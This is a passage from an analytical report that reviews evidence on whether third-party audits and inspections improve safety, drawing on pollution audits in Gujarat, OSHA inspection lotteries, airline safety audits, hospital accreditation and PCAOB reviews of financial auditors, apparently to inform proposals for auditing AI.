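There is better evidence on the bonus for accuracy, which started a year after the other changes. The pollution levels that auditors reported under the new rules then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although something else that changed for those plants at the same time could also explain the jump. Copying only one part of the package, such as paying AI auditors from a common pool, which is one of the options that Brundage and colleagues list, may not produce the same result.

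Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. They warn that the effects might shrink over time, for example if the re-checkers began colluding with the auditors. The state later adopted random assignment and central payment for all third-party pollution audits, according to a grant summary in the Grantome database.

### Twice as many inspections, little more compliance

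The same team ran another trial in Gujarat at the same time, on the board's own inspections. The board doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and had to assign the extra visits at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly.

Doubling the number of inspections did little to reduce pollution because the board was already concentrating its ordinary inspections on the plants it suspected most. Half of all plants received fewer than one visit a year, while those the board expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. The extra random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the board targeted itself, and the board rarely imposed its harshest penalties on other plants. In the deterrence model, the extra visits mostly raised the chance of a check at plants where the expected penalty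 stayed low. The audit reform did reduce pollution, because it produced more accurate reports on plants that faced severe penalties.

The researchers compared targeted inspections with random ones by modelling how the board chooses plants to inspect and how plants respond. In their simulations, inspections of plants the board chose reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random inspections. The researchers took key parameters for the model from the experiment but did not measure the threefold difference directly, so that estimate is only as reliable as the model.

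Such a difference could arise if, for example, one plant in ten is an extreme violator and only extreme violators clean up after a visit. Inspectors who choose plants at random will reach an extreme violator on 10% of their visits. Inspectors who use complaints and old records to raise that to 30% will have three times the effect, even though most of their visits still go to plants that will not clean up. The Gujarat board's information was poor, and the researchers conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Honest audits could be one source of better information, so audits and inspections may work best together.

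### Random inspections in California

Lower pollution should mean less illness, but the Gujarat trials didn't measure health. Researchers can get closer to harm by studying workplace inspections, because injured workers file insurance claims. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, studied 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, had picked at random for inspection. Compared with 409 similar workplaces, injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. (The published confidence intervals appear to be on a log scale. Converted to percentages, they run from about 2% to 16% for injuries and from 8% to 40% for costs.)

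In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) explained why the team used insurance claims instead of employers' injury logs. Inspectors often find gaps in these logs and order the employer to fill them, which can make it look as if an inspection caused injuries. After the federal safety agency fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled.

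The researchers found no sign that inspections led to job losses. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others. Estimated effects on employment, payroll and sales were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the sales estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 8%.

How much weight these results deserve depends on what Cal/OSHA randomised. It selected workplaces to inspect at random, but the researchers did not know which workplaces were in the selection pool, so they couldn't identify those that were not selected. They instead matched each inspected firm with an uninspected one in the same industry and region, choosing the closest in number of employees if there were several candidates. Inspectors also had some discretion over whether to visit the workplaces on their list.

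Levine told Congress that the study was a randomised controlled trial, the "gold standard" for evaluation. CLEAR, an evidence clearinghouse at the US Department of Labor, classified it as non-experimental and rated its causal evidence as moderate. CLEAR's description is more accurate, because the controls came from matching, not the lottery. Even so, the two groups had similar injury records and trends beforehand. Random selection also removed a serious problem with earlier research, which arose because inspectors often visit after an accident, when injury rates are unusually high and would probably fall anyway.

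### A lottery with known losers

The same three researchers later found a better study design at the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). For years, OSHA used a survey to list workplaces with high injury rates. A local office that couldn't inspect every workplace on its list entered the number it could manage, and software picked that many at random. This time the researchers had records of both the workplaces the software picked and the ones it passed over, 13,251 in all, from the 2001 to 2010 lists.

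The pre-specified analysis found a modest reduction in injuries. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary from the foundation that supported the study, reports a 3% reduction in injuries that kept someone off work among the workplaces that OSHA's software selected, over the year of the inspection and the next three. Inspectors reached only about 80% of the selected workplaces, which implies a reduction of about 4%, or 0.8 injuries, per inspection. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

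In the published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate a larger effect, with each inspection preventing 2.4 serious injuries, or 9%, over five years. Part of the difference probably comes from workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected later. After four years, 78% of the selected workplaces had been inspected under the programme, but so had 28% of the others, according to the paper's online appendix. The lottery had therefore changed whether inspections took place at only about half of the workplaces, and dividing 3% by one half to get the effect per inspection gives 6%. The longer period and other choices in the analysis presumably account for the rest. The estimate varies so much with the method that the closeness of this 9% to California's 9.4% is less reassuring than it looks.

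Another weakness is that employers reported their own injury figures to OSHA. An inspection might lead them to keep fuller records, which would hide some of the benefit, or to report fewer injuries to keep inspectors away, which would exaggerate it. The researchers tried to limit this problem by concentrating on serious injuries, which are harder to leave out.

Even the smaller estimate makes inspections look fairly cheap. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so the agency spent roughly $1,400 to $4,300 for each serious injury prevented. (This leaves out what employers spent on fixing hazards.)

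Reviews that include studies without random assignment can give higher estimates. Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections*, combined studies from Europe and North America and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces, with a confidence interval from 3% to 43%. The only study they class as a randomised trial measured sick leave and found no statistically significant effect. They also describe an earlier review by Dyreborg and colleagues, which found that enforcing safety laws reduced the odds of an accident by about 5% over three years or more. That is much closer to the results of OSHA's lottery. An ordinary inspection seems more likely to reduce injuries by a single-digit percentage than by 25%, though effects may well differ between countries and types of visit.

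### Choosing whom to check

OSHA chose workplaces with bad injury records. The OSHA researchers argue in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) that this may not be the best use of its inspectors. A workplace with many injuries two years ago may have fixed the cause since, and another may have hazards that an inspection would do little to reduce.

OSHA chose many past inspections by lottery, so Johnson and colleagues could estimate what other ways of choosing would have achieved. They find that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the workplaces where a machine-learning model predicted that inspections would reduce injuries most. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well, and that rule is simpler to explain. The gains were similar when the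 researchers trained their models only on the 2001–2006 lists and applied them to later years, so the method doesn't depend on data that OSHA would have lacked. But these are estimates from past inspections, and a trial of the new targeting rule would be stronger evidence.

Companies may also change their behaviour once they understand how a regulator chooses its inspections. *Slippery Fish*, by Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, reports a randomised trial of enforcement against illegal fish sales, run with Chile's fisheries agency. Predictable checks worked less well because sellers learned to exploit loopholes. Frequent checks were also less effective, perhaps because they gave sellers more chances to learn how the inspectors worked. An information campaign aimed at consumers was almost as cost-effective as enforcement, and the government chose to expand it. These results support the worry about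 auditors who examine the same controls every year, and they give another reason why doubling the number of checks may achieve less than expected.

### Safety committees in Bangladesh

A check can also target a company's own system for finding hazards, as management-based regulation does. After the Rana Plaza building collapsed in 2013, killing 1,134 garment workers, Bangladesh required factories to have safety committees that included workers and managers. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) tested what happened when a group of 29 clothing buyers, including Walmart and Target, enforced this law on their suppliers. The buyers briefly trained committee members at a randomly chosen half of 84 factories and then monitored those committees for six months, leaving the other half until later.

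Committees at the monitored factories met more often and did more risk assessments. Scores on an index of physical safety and safety awareness rose by 0.16 standard deviations. At the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers visiting the clinic fell by 15–16%. Official injury registers showed slightly more injuries, mostly minor ones, which Boudreau attributes to better reporting. A regulator who looked only at the registers could have concluded that the committees made factories more dangerous. Boudreau found no harm to wages, employment or productivity.

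Well-managed factories accounted for most of the gains. Badly managed ones did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. Some months later, compliance with the committee law was still higher at the monitored factories, but the difference in physical safety was no longer statistically significant. If the pattern holds elsewhere, checks on management systems may do least for the companies that most need to improve, at least when those companies get no help to manage better.

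### Rare disasters and missing penalties

Boudreau says the Bangladesh trial was unsuitable for studying deaths and severe injuries, even though a disaster had prompted the law. Much larger trials would have the same problem with rare catastrophes. Suppose one workplace in 10,000 has a disaster each year, and inspections halve this risk. In a trial with as many workplaces as the OSHA lottery, split evenly and followed for five years, the uninspected half would have about 3.3 disasters and the inspected half about 1.7, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers would need to follow about 174,000 workplaces for five years, some 13 times as many as in the OSHA lottery.

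Researchers can instead study frequent harms and hope that the results carry over to rare, severe ones. That is reasonable if the same faults cause both. A missing machine guard, for example, may cause many cuts and an occasional death. But a check that reduces everyday injuries may do nothing to prevent a disaster with other causes, such as the Deepwater Horizon explosion.

The trials also measure only what an extra or better check adds to an existing system. Plants under the old rules in Gujarat still had a regulator, and workplaces that OSHA's lottery did not select could still be inspected another year. If the possibility of an inspection makes every employer more careful, comparing inspected and uninspected workplaces will miss that benefit.

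Most of these checks could also lead to penalties. In the year before the Gujarat trial, the board cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants that later submitted audits. OSHA's inspectors could issue fines, and the Bangladeshi factories depended on orders from the companies monitoring them. Boudreau cites a non-randomised study of suppliers to the clothing company Gap in which a failing audit grade improved compliance if it came with a threat of fewer orders. An audit without such a threat might still help a company that wants advice or fears bad publicity, but these trials provide very little evidence about that.

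## Safety records of audited airlines, workplaces and hospitals

Air crashes are too rare to study in randomised trials, but airlines made 38.7 million flights in 2025, and their trade association records whether the airline in each accident had passed the association's safety audit. Airlines that pass have far fewer accidents per flight than those that don't. They also tend to fly different aircraft in different places, so the audits may explain only part of the difference. Researchers have compared workplaces and hospitals more carefully and found smaller or less consistent effects.

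### What the airline audit covers

In the 1990s, airlines usually audited another airline before selling seats on its flights, to protect their own reputations. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents most of the world's large airlines, estimated that overlapping audits cost the industry more than $3 billion over the decade, according to *The interaction of private and public regulatory governance*. In 2001, IATA began work on the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), a single audit whose results airlines could share.

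IOSA assesses an airline's management and control systems in eight areas, including flight operations, maintenance, cargo and security. Its manual contained 916 standards in mid-2026, according to an IATA fact sheet (2026). An auditor might ask whether the airline has a procedure for tracking repairs and whether its records show that staff follow it. The audit checks procedures and records, and does not establish that any particular aircraft is fit to fly. An airline joins the IOSA registry once it has corrected any problems the auditors found. Airlines have traditionally been audited every two years.

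The American aviation regulator accepts IOSA results when American airlines take on foreign partners, and the European Union's regulator uses them when authorising foreign airlines. In 2009, IATA made the audit a condition of membership. By May 2026 the registry listed 449 airlines, 94 of which were not IATA members.

Since 2022, IATA has been moving to audits that focus on each airline's main risks. The 229 such audits in 2025 found, on average, twice as many failures to meet a standard as conventional audits did, although they covered fewer standards. Conventional audits had probably been missing many failures, unless the airlines that had the new audits first were unusually weak.

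### Accident rates in 2025

Airlines on the registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 2.55 for other airlines, according to IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026). The same document makes it possible to check these rates. Registered airlines had 30 of the year's 51 accidents and made about 3.7 times as many flights as the others. Dividing 38.7 million flights in that proportion gives 30.47 million for registered airlines and 8.23 million for the rest:

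30 accidents ÷ 30.47 million flights = 0.98 per million

21 accidents ÷ 8.23 million flights = 2.55 per million

Unregistered airlines therefore had accidents about 2.6 times as often. Because there were so few accidents, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 4.5, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The averages for 2021 to 2025 are similar, at 0.92 for registered airlines and 2.40 for unregistered ones.

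The accident rate mainly measures damage to aircraft, since only eight of the 51 accidents were fatal. IATA counts an event as an accident if someone dies or if the damage is severe enough, for example if repairs cost more than $1 million. The most common types included tail strikes, landing gear problems and aircraft leaving the runway.

The figures on deaths are much less stable. IATA calculates "fatality risk" by adding up the share of people on board who died in each accident, so a crash with no survivors counts as one and a crash that kills half the people on board counts as a half. This risk rose from 0.06 per million flights in 2024 to 0.17 in 2025, and from 0.00 to 0.45 among unregistered airlines. Nearly all the fatality risk in 2024 was therefore at airlines that had passed the audit, and that year alone could make the audit look useless or worse. The 0.45 for 2025 is equivalent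 to fewer than four crashes without survivors, and IATA notes that two crashes caused over 77% of that year's deaths on board. One year of fatality figures is therefore very weak evidence for or against the audit, including 2023, which IATA highlights in its fact sheet because registered airlines had no fatal accidents that year.

### Why audited airlines might be safer anyway

IATA acknowledges that unregistered airlines fly mainly turboprops, while registered airlines fly mostly jets. In 2025, turboprops had 4.08 accidents per million flights and jets had 1.03. Those rates imply about 3.7 million turboprop flights worldwide. If unregistered airlines had made all of those flights, and every airline had the average accident rate for each type of aircraft it flew, unregistered airlines would have had about 2.4 accidents per million flights and registered airlines 1.03. That difference is most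 of the actual gap, and it would exist even if the audit had no effect.

That calculation is an upper bound, because registered airlines also fly turboprops, and turboprops may have a high accident rate partly because unaudited airlines operate so many of them. IATA's member airlines, which are on the registry if they are eligible for the audit, had 1.08 accidents per million turboprop flights, compared with 4.08 for all turboprops. Their jets had 0.70 accidents per million flights, compared with 1.03 for all jets. So engine type does not explain all of the difference in accident rates. But turboprops vary a lot, and five of the 15 that had accidents in 2025 were Antonovs, a family of Soviet designs that few large airlines fly.

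Where an airline flies also matters. African airlines had 7.86 accidents per million flights and North Asian airlines had 0.16, a difference far larger than the one between registered and unregistered airlines. Within Africa, IATA members had a rate of 1.60 and non-members 22.62, but that comparison is based on only seven accidents. In Asia-Pacific, members had a higher rate than non-members, 1.08 against 0.50. Regions differ in their regulators, weather and airports, none of which an airline can control. IATA reports that airport facilities, such as rigid obstacles near runways, contributed to 16% of accidents in 2025.

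The registry is also designed to admit safer airlines. IOSA's creators had a saying that "every well managed airline would meet the IOSA standards", which suggests they expected good airlines to pass without changing much. When IATA made the audit compulsory, 23 airlines lost their membership. If those airlines had worse records than the rest, the members' average accident rate would have fallen even if no airline had become safer.

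IATA's fact sheet nevertheless describes the audit as "demonstrated to improve safety performance", citing the difference in accident rates. IATA runs the audit, classifies the accidents and represents the airlines, so it has an obvious interest in the conclusion. The accident counts seem sound, but they cannot support such a strong causal claim. A better test would compare the change in each airline's record after its first audit with the change at similar airlines that never joined. The 2009 rule would be a good place to start, because it pushed airlines that had not chosen the audit to join.

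For an airline choosing a partner, a registered airline is a safer choice on average, whether the audit made it safe or only identified it as safe. A regulator considering compulsory audits needs to know which is true, because forcing weak companies through an audit helps only if the audit changes them.

### Audits of governments

Since 1999, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets global aviation standards, has audited whether each state has the laws, staff and procedures to supervise its own aviation industry. Its auditors use a list of questions (790 in the edition used from 2022 to 2024) and mark each answer satisfactory or not. A state's "effective implementation" score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. The global average was 68.67% at the end of 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety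 Oversight Audit Programme*.

Every question in ICAO's audits has the same weight, so a state can lose as many points for having a poor procedure for amending its regulations as for failing to follow up a known hazard. ICAO now calculates an additional score from the questions that matter most to operational safety.

The questions cover eight "critical elements" of a supervision system. The average scores below are for the 159 states that ICAO compared over ten years.

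| Critical element | 2014 | 2024 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation legislation | 73.9% | 78.3% | +4.4 |
| Operating regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% | +9.1 |
| State agencies and their functions | 60.8% | 72.6% | +11.8 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% | +14.7 |
| Guidance and tools | 63.8% | 71.7% | +7.9 |
| Licensing and approval | 69.4% | 74.0% | +4.6 |
| Surveillance of the industry | 58.6% | 63.1% | +4.5 |
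| Resolving safety issues | 55.1% | 57.1% | +2.0 |

Scores rose by an average of 9.6 points on the first five elements, which concern what a state sets up, but by less than four on the last three, which concern what it then does. Resolving safety issues had the lowest score in 2024 and the smallest gain over the decade. After 25 years of ICAO audits, governments on average still had satisfactory answers to only 57.14% of the questions about fixing known problems.

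ICAO also claims that the start of the audits, "together with other contributing factors" such as better technology, helped to reduce accidents. It compares the number of fatal accidents each year from 1975 to 2024, which fell, with a projection that applies the lowest accident rate of 1975–1999 to each year's air traffic.

The projection assumes that, without the audits and those other factors, flying would never have become safer than in its best year before 2000, even though aircraft, navigation and training were all changing. If accident rates had been falling by only 3% a year for reasons unrelated to the audits, they would have more than halved over 25 years. ICAO has no comparison group of unaudited states, and could hardly have one now that it has audited 187 of its 193 members. It also doesn't estimate how much of the fall the audits caused, so the comparison shows only that flying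 became safer.

ICAO's other evidence is that states tend to improve from one audit to the next. The score rose in 50 cases, by an average of about 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of about 15. The overall gain was 4.94 points. These large swings could mean that supervision itself changes quickly, or that the score depends heavily on who conducts the audit and when. The score also measures compliance rather than harm.

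### The rest of aviation's safety system

Audits are one of many protections for airline passengers. Brundage and colleagues credit commercial aviation's record in rich countries to a combination that includes advance approval of new designs, simulator and flight tests with human pilots, compulsory reporting of accidents and major incidents, government-funded research and, occasionally, criminal charges. They add that the industry's interests are well aligned with the public's, since a crash is bad for business. (Design approval can fail as well, as it did with Boeing.)

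Incident reporting gives airlines information about dangers that have not yet killed anyone. British Airways set up a system in the early 1990s that let staff report incidents without fear of punishment. Reports rose from 2,500 in 1992 to more than 8,000 in 1999 as staff came to trust the system. A rising count can therefore be a good sign. Other airlines later pooled their reports through IATA, which restricts access to the data partly because it fears that outsiders would misread it.

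Accident investigators then work out what went wrong so that every airline can learn from a crash, but this part of the system is weaker than its reputation. According to IATA, only 63% of accidents from 2019 to 2023 have a published final report, ranging from 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, to 19% in Africa, which has the highest accident rate. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a paper about combining accident databases, cites interviews in which pilots flying in Greece said fear of blame and career damage discouraged them from reporting incidents.

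These protections work together, so it may not be meaningful to ask what share of the safety comes from audits. Suppose an industry would have 100 accidents a year without any protection, and that audits and incident reporting each prevent half of the accidents that would otherwise happen. With both in place, 25 remain. Audits prevent 50 accidents if they are introduced first, but only 25 if incident reporting is already there. Audits can also make the other protections work better, for instance by checking that an airline has an incident-reporting system. IATA, in turn, uses incident data to decide what its auditors should look at. An industry that copied aviation's audits without its incident reports, investigations and design approval would have no good reason to expect aviation's results.

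### Certified workplaces

Workplace injuries are common enough for researchers to compare audited and unaudited sites. OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, was an international standard for managing health and safety at work. It required a company to have certain processes, such as a procedure for identifying hazards, but not to reach any particular level of safety.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined records from some of the largest certification bodies with American government data on injuries at individual workplaces. They found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. They then compared how injuries changed at certified workplaces and at similar uncertified ones. They estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%,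 and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) found no reduction in accidents from certified safety management at Danish workplaces. The study used a national insurance register to compare 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety management with 12,297 similar ones that did not. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14% lower two years before certification, and it was 15% lower three years after. The study found no decrease in less serious accidents either.

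The two studies may be measuring different things, since the Danish team looked mainly at severe accidents and the American team at all recorded cases. The American figures come from employers' own records, as in the OSHA lottery, and may leave out some injuries. In the Danish data, a company's safety may improve before it is certified because it is preparing for the audit, and Dyreborg and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell this improvement apart from self-selection. An effect of 20% is also about twice the largest estimate from the studies of randomly selected US inspections, in which inspectors could issue fines. The true effect of certification is probably well below 20%, and it could be close to zero for severe accidents.

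In both studies, certified workplaces were safer on average, so a certificate gives customers some evidence of safety. But before 2024, customers had little data from which to learn that certification did not cause the whole difference.

### Accredited hospitals

American hospitals show that they meet federal standards mainly through review by a private accreditor, the largest of which is the Joint Commission, or through a survey by a state agency. Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, studied 4,400 hospitals, 3,337 of them accredited. They found no meaningful differences in pat-ient outcomes between accredited hospitals and those surveyed by state agencies, and no sign that patients did better at hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission than at those accredited by others.

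Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, pointed out that large, wealthy hospitals are more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation, and that people expect such hospitals to have better outcomes. He said the small difference "really makes you worry" (Advisory Board, 2018). If accredited hospitals started with an advantage, they should have looked better even if accreditation did nothing.

However, the study compared one kind of check with another. It is evidence that private accreditation adds little to a government survey, but it doesn't show whether either is useful. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* has the same limitation, because it compared the Joint Commission with a rival accreditor. It found that heart failure patients were less likely to die at hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, but that most other outcomes were similar.

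Pellegrini (2019), in a column for the American College of Surgeons, defended accreditation against the study by Lam and colleagues. He argued that researchers should judge accreditation by the outcomes it is meant to improve. That is fair, but patients might reasonably expect those outcomes to include survival. He also cited a count of 170 published articles with statistical analyses, of which 79% favoured accreditation or certification and 2% were negative. But counting articles gives a weak before-and-after study as much weight as a strong one, and journals may be more likely to publish positive results.

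*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* looked only at patients' health and found a smaller majority of positive results. Of 24 studies, 15 reported benefits, five reported no benefit, and none found overall harm. Study design can make a large difference to the results. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found that deaths within 30 days of a heart attack or stroke fell after South Korean hospitals gained accreditation. But it compared the same hospitals before and after, so the fall may reflect general improvements in treatment. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* used a comparison group and found no significant improvement in effectiveness, efficiency or safety. Deaths in accredited hospitals may even have increased. The researchers suspected that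 accreditation had attracted sicker patients, but thought this less likely because deaths from heart attacks also rose.

### While the surveyors are in the building

*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) avoids most of these problems by comparing each hospital with itself. It covers patients at 1,984 hospitals who were insured by Medicare, the American public programme mainly for older people. It compares patients admitted during a Joint Commission inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. The inspectors arrive unannounced, so a hospital can't easily arrange to have healthier patients that week.

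Of the patients admitted in survey weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks, or about 1.8 fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions, according to Healthcare Dive. Mortality fell most at major teaching hospitals, from 6.41% to 5.93%. After adjusting for differences between patients, Barnett and colleagues estimated the fall at these hospitals to be 0.38 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.74. The number of admissions and the length of stay did not change significantly.

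The most likely explanation is that staff take more care when surveyors are watching, though the study did not identify what they did differently. This is some of the best evidence that a check without an immediate fine can affect death rates. It also suggests that the benefit is brief. If a hospital has one survey week every three years and goes back to normal afterwards, its death rate over the whole period falls by only about 0.001 percentage points. Healthcare Dive reported that the same vigilance all year at large teaching hospitals could prevent 3,600 deaths, but that assumes staff could sustain it.

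The result also suggests that audits can overstate safety. The surveyors saw better care than patients usually received, even though the hospitals had no notice of the visit. An audit that a company has weeks to prepare for could overstate safety even more.

### How the choice of auditor changes the findings

Violation counts are easier to collect than death or injury counts, so audit programmes often use them to track progress. But violation counts depend heavily on who does the audit. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, studied 11,099 audits of 3,289 factories that supplied a large clothing retailer. The retailer's own staff did 28% of the audits, and outside firms did the rest. Both checked compliance with the same code of conduct on working conditions. The retailer chose and paid the outside firms, so the factories had no direct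 financial influence over them.

The retailer tended to send its own staff to factories with worse records, which would make those auditors look stricter than they were. Palmarozzo and her co-authors Jodi Short and Michael Toffel therefore matched audits of similar factories that had similar previous results. The retailer's staff recorded 57% more new violations than other auditors did, an average of 6.5 per audit compared with 4.3. The difference was about 20% in a model that used nearly all the audits.

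The researchers' explanation is that auditors can fail by covering up for the factory or by doing less thorough work to save effort. Independence from the factory makes cover-ups less likely, but may make audits less thorough if nobody supervises the auditor closely. The retailer also had more reason than an outside firm to find the truth, because if a factory turned out to be dangerous, newspapers would name the brand and probably not the auditor. Outside auditors recorded about 21% more violations at the same factory once the retailer's own staff were also working in that country, perhaps because the retailer could then check their work more easily.

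Compared with a new lead auditor from the same firm, an auditor who had led the previous visit recorded about 30% fewer new violations, while an auditor from a different firm recorded about 29% more. A factory that kept the same auditor could therefore appear to improve when nothing had changed. In another part of the dissertation, Palmarozzo found that auditors recorded fewer violations when they worked remotely.

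These researchers treat an audit that finds more violations as a better one. That is reasonable when comparing audits of the same factory, but nobody independently repeated the audits, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and some of the extra violations could have been trivial or mistaken. The gap remained when the researchers counted only major violations, which makes it less likely that the retailer's staff were only recording more minor ones.

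Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, had earlier found similar patterns in almost 17,000 audits. Auditors reported fewer violations if they had visited the factory before, had less training or experience, or worked in an all-male team, and also if the factory paid for the audit. But factories that pay for an audit may often choose the auditor as well, so it is hard to know which matters. *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits* separated the two effects in a behavioural experiment and found that auditors became more lenient when the supplier could choose its auditor, but not when the supplier merely paid. The Gujarat trial had changed both at once. If the experiment's result holds outside the laboratory, a regulator could let companies keep paying for audits as long as somebody else picks the auditor, which would be much cheaper for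 the public than funding the audits.

In her dissertation, Palmarozzo finds that factories were more likely to fix violations when the buyer behind the audit took a larger share of their output, and when that buyer had more alternative suppliers.

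## What financial audits and bank supervision have achieved

Few industries check their auditors as closely as finance does. A public regulator has inspected the auditors of American listed companies for more than twenty years, and those inspections have probably improved audits. But auditors uncover only a small share of known frauds, and German banks understated their risks even when they used models that supervisors had approved.

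### What an auditor promises

A financial auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts present its finances fairly under the accounting rules. The opinion provides "reasonable assurance" (high confidence, but not certainty) that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. A misstatement is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable investor. For a company with $1 billion in profits, a lost $5,000 invoice would not be material, but $200 million of invented sales would be.

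The auditor tests samples of transactions, asks banks to confirm balances, attends stock counts and challenges management's estimates before reaching an opinion. None of this establishes that the business is sound or that its managers are honest. A company with a bad strategy can still deserve a clean opinion if it reports its losses accurately. The auditor must warn if there is substantial doubt that the company can stay in business over the next year or so, but a clean opinion is not a forecast that it will. Managers who collude to forge documents can also deceive a careful auditor, which is one reason the assurance is only "reasonable".

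### The rules written after Enron

Enron, an energy company in Houston, disclosed in October 2001 that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, was asking about conflicts of interest in its partnerships. It was bankrupt by December. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also audited about a fifth of large American listed companies. In 2002, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction three years later, but by then Andersen had lost its clients.

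Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their company's accounts. Independent directors, rather than managers, choose the auditor, though the company still pays the auditor. Management must report every year on the company's internal controls over financial reporting. These are procedures that prevent or catch errors, such as a rule that two people approve each large payment. At larger companies, the auditor gives a separate opinion on those controls.

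The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the SEC supervises, to inspect audit firms that had previously reviewed one another. The board inspects firms with 100 or more listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It publishes the faults it finds in individual audits. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control confidential for 12 months, then publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problem. In September, the board expanded two earlier reports to include criticisms that the firms had not addressed in time (PCAOB, 2026).

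### What the inspectors find

The PCAOB's most widely used measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates for the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
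| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

A deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean false accounts. In 2025, PCAOB inspectors found three deficient audits at Deloitte but did not establish that the audit opinion was wrong in any of them (*2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP*, 2026). In one case, Deloitte had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices a client used to record revenue in some of its units. Inspectors often can't tell whether the accounts were wrong, because they see the auditor's files and the client's public disclosures but not the client's books. They mostly judge whether the audit was thorough, rather than measuring again as the engineering colleges in Gujarat could do with pollution.

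The rates don't describe ordinary audits either. Of the 64 Deloitte audits, the inspectors chose 48 for their risk and 12 at random, and a team working on current topics chose the other four. The inspectors read parts of each audit, usually the difficult ones. All of Deloitte's deficient audits in 2024 and 2025 came from the risk-based group, so none of the 24 chosen at random in those years was deficient. By the rule of three, the true rate among Deloitte's audits could still be as high as about 12%.

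The fall at the Big Four from 20% to 8% in a single year is harder to interpret. EY credits its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, is sceptical in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). He calculates that chance alone would produce such a fall about once in 14,000 times, and that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14–17%. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to shrink its staff. Audit firms can contest draft findings before the board and then ask the SEC to review them. Kramer suspects that some firms succeeded, but concedes that he is speculating about a confidential process.

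Better auditors and more lenient inspectors would both lower the rate, so we can't tell from the rate which explanation is right. PCAOB staff still found deficiencies in 66% of the brokerage audits they inspected in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). But those figures don't test Kramer's suspicion, which is about the largest and most influential firms. Future rates may be even harder to compare with past ones because the PCAOB's new chair wants to revamp the inspections, as Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*.

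### Whether inspection improves audits

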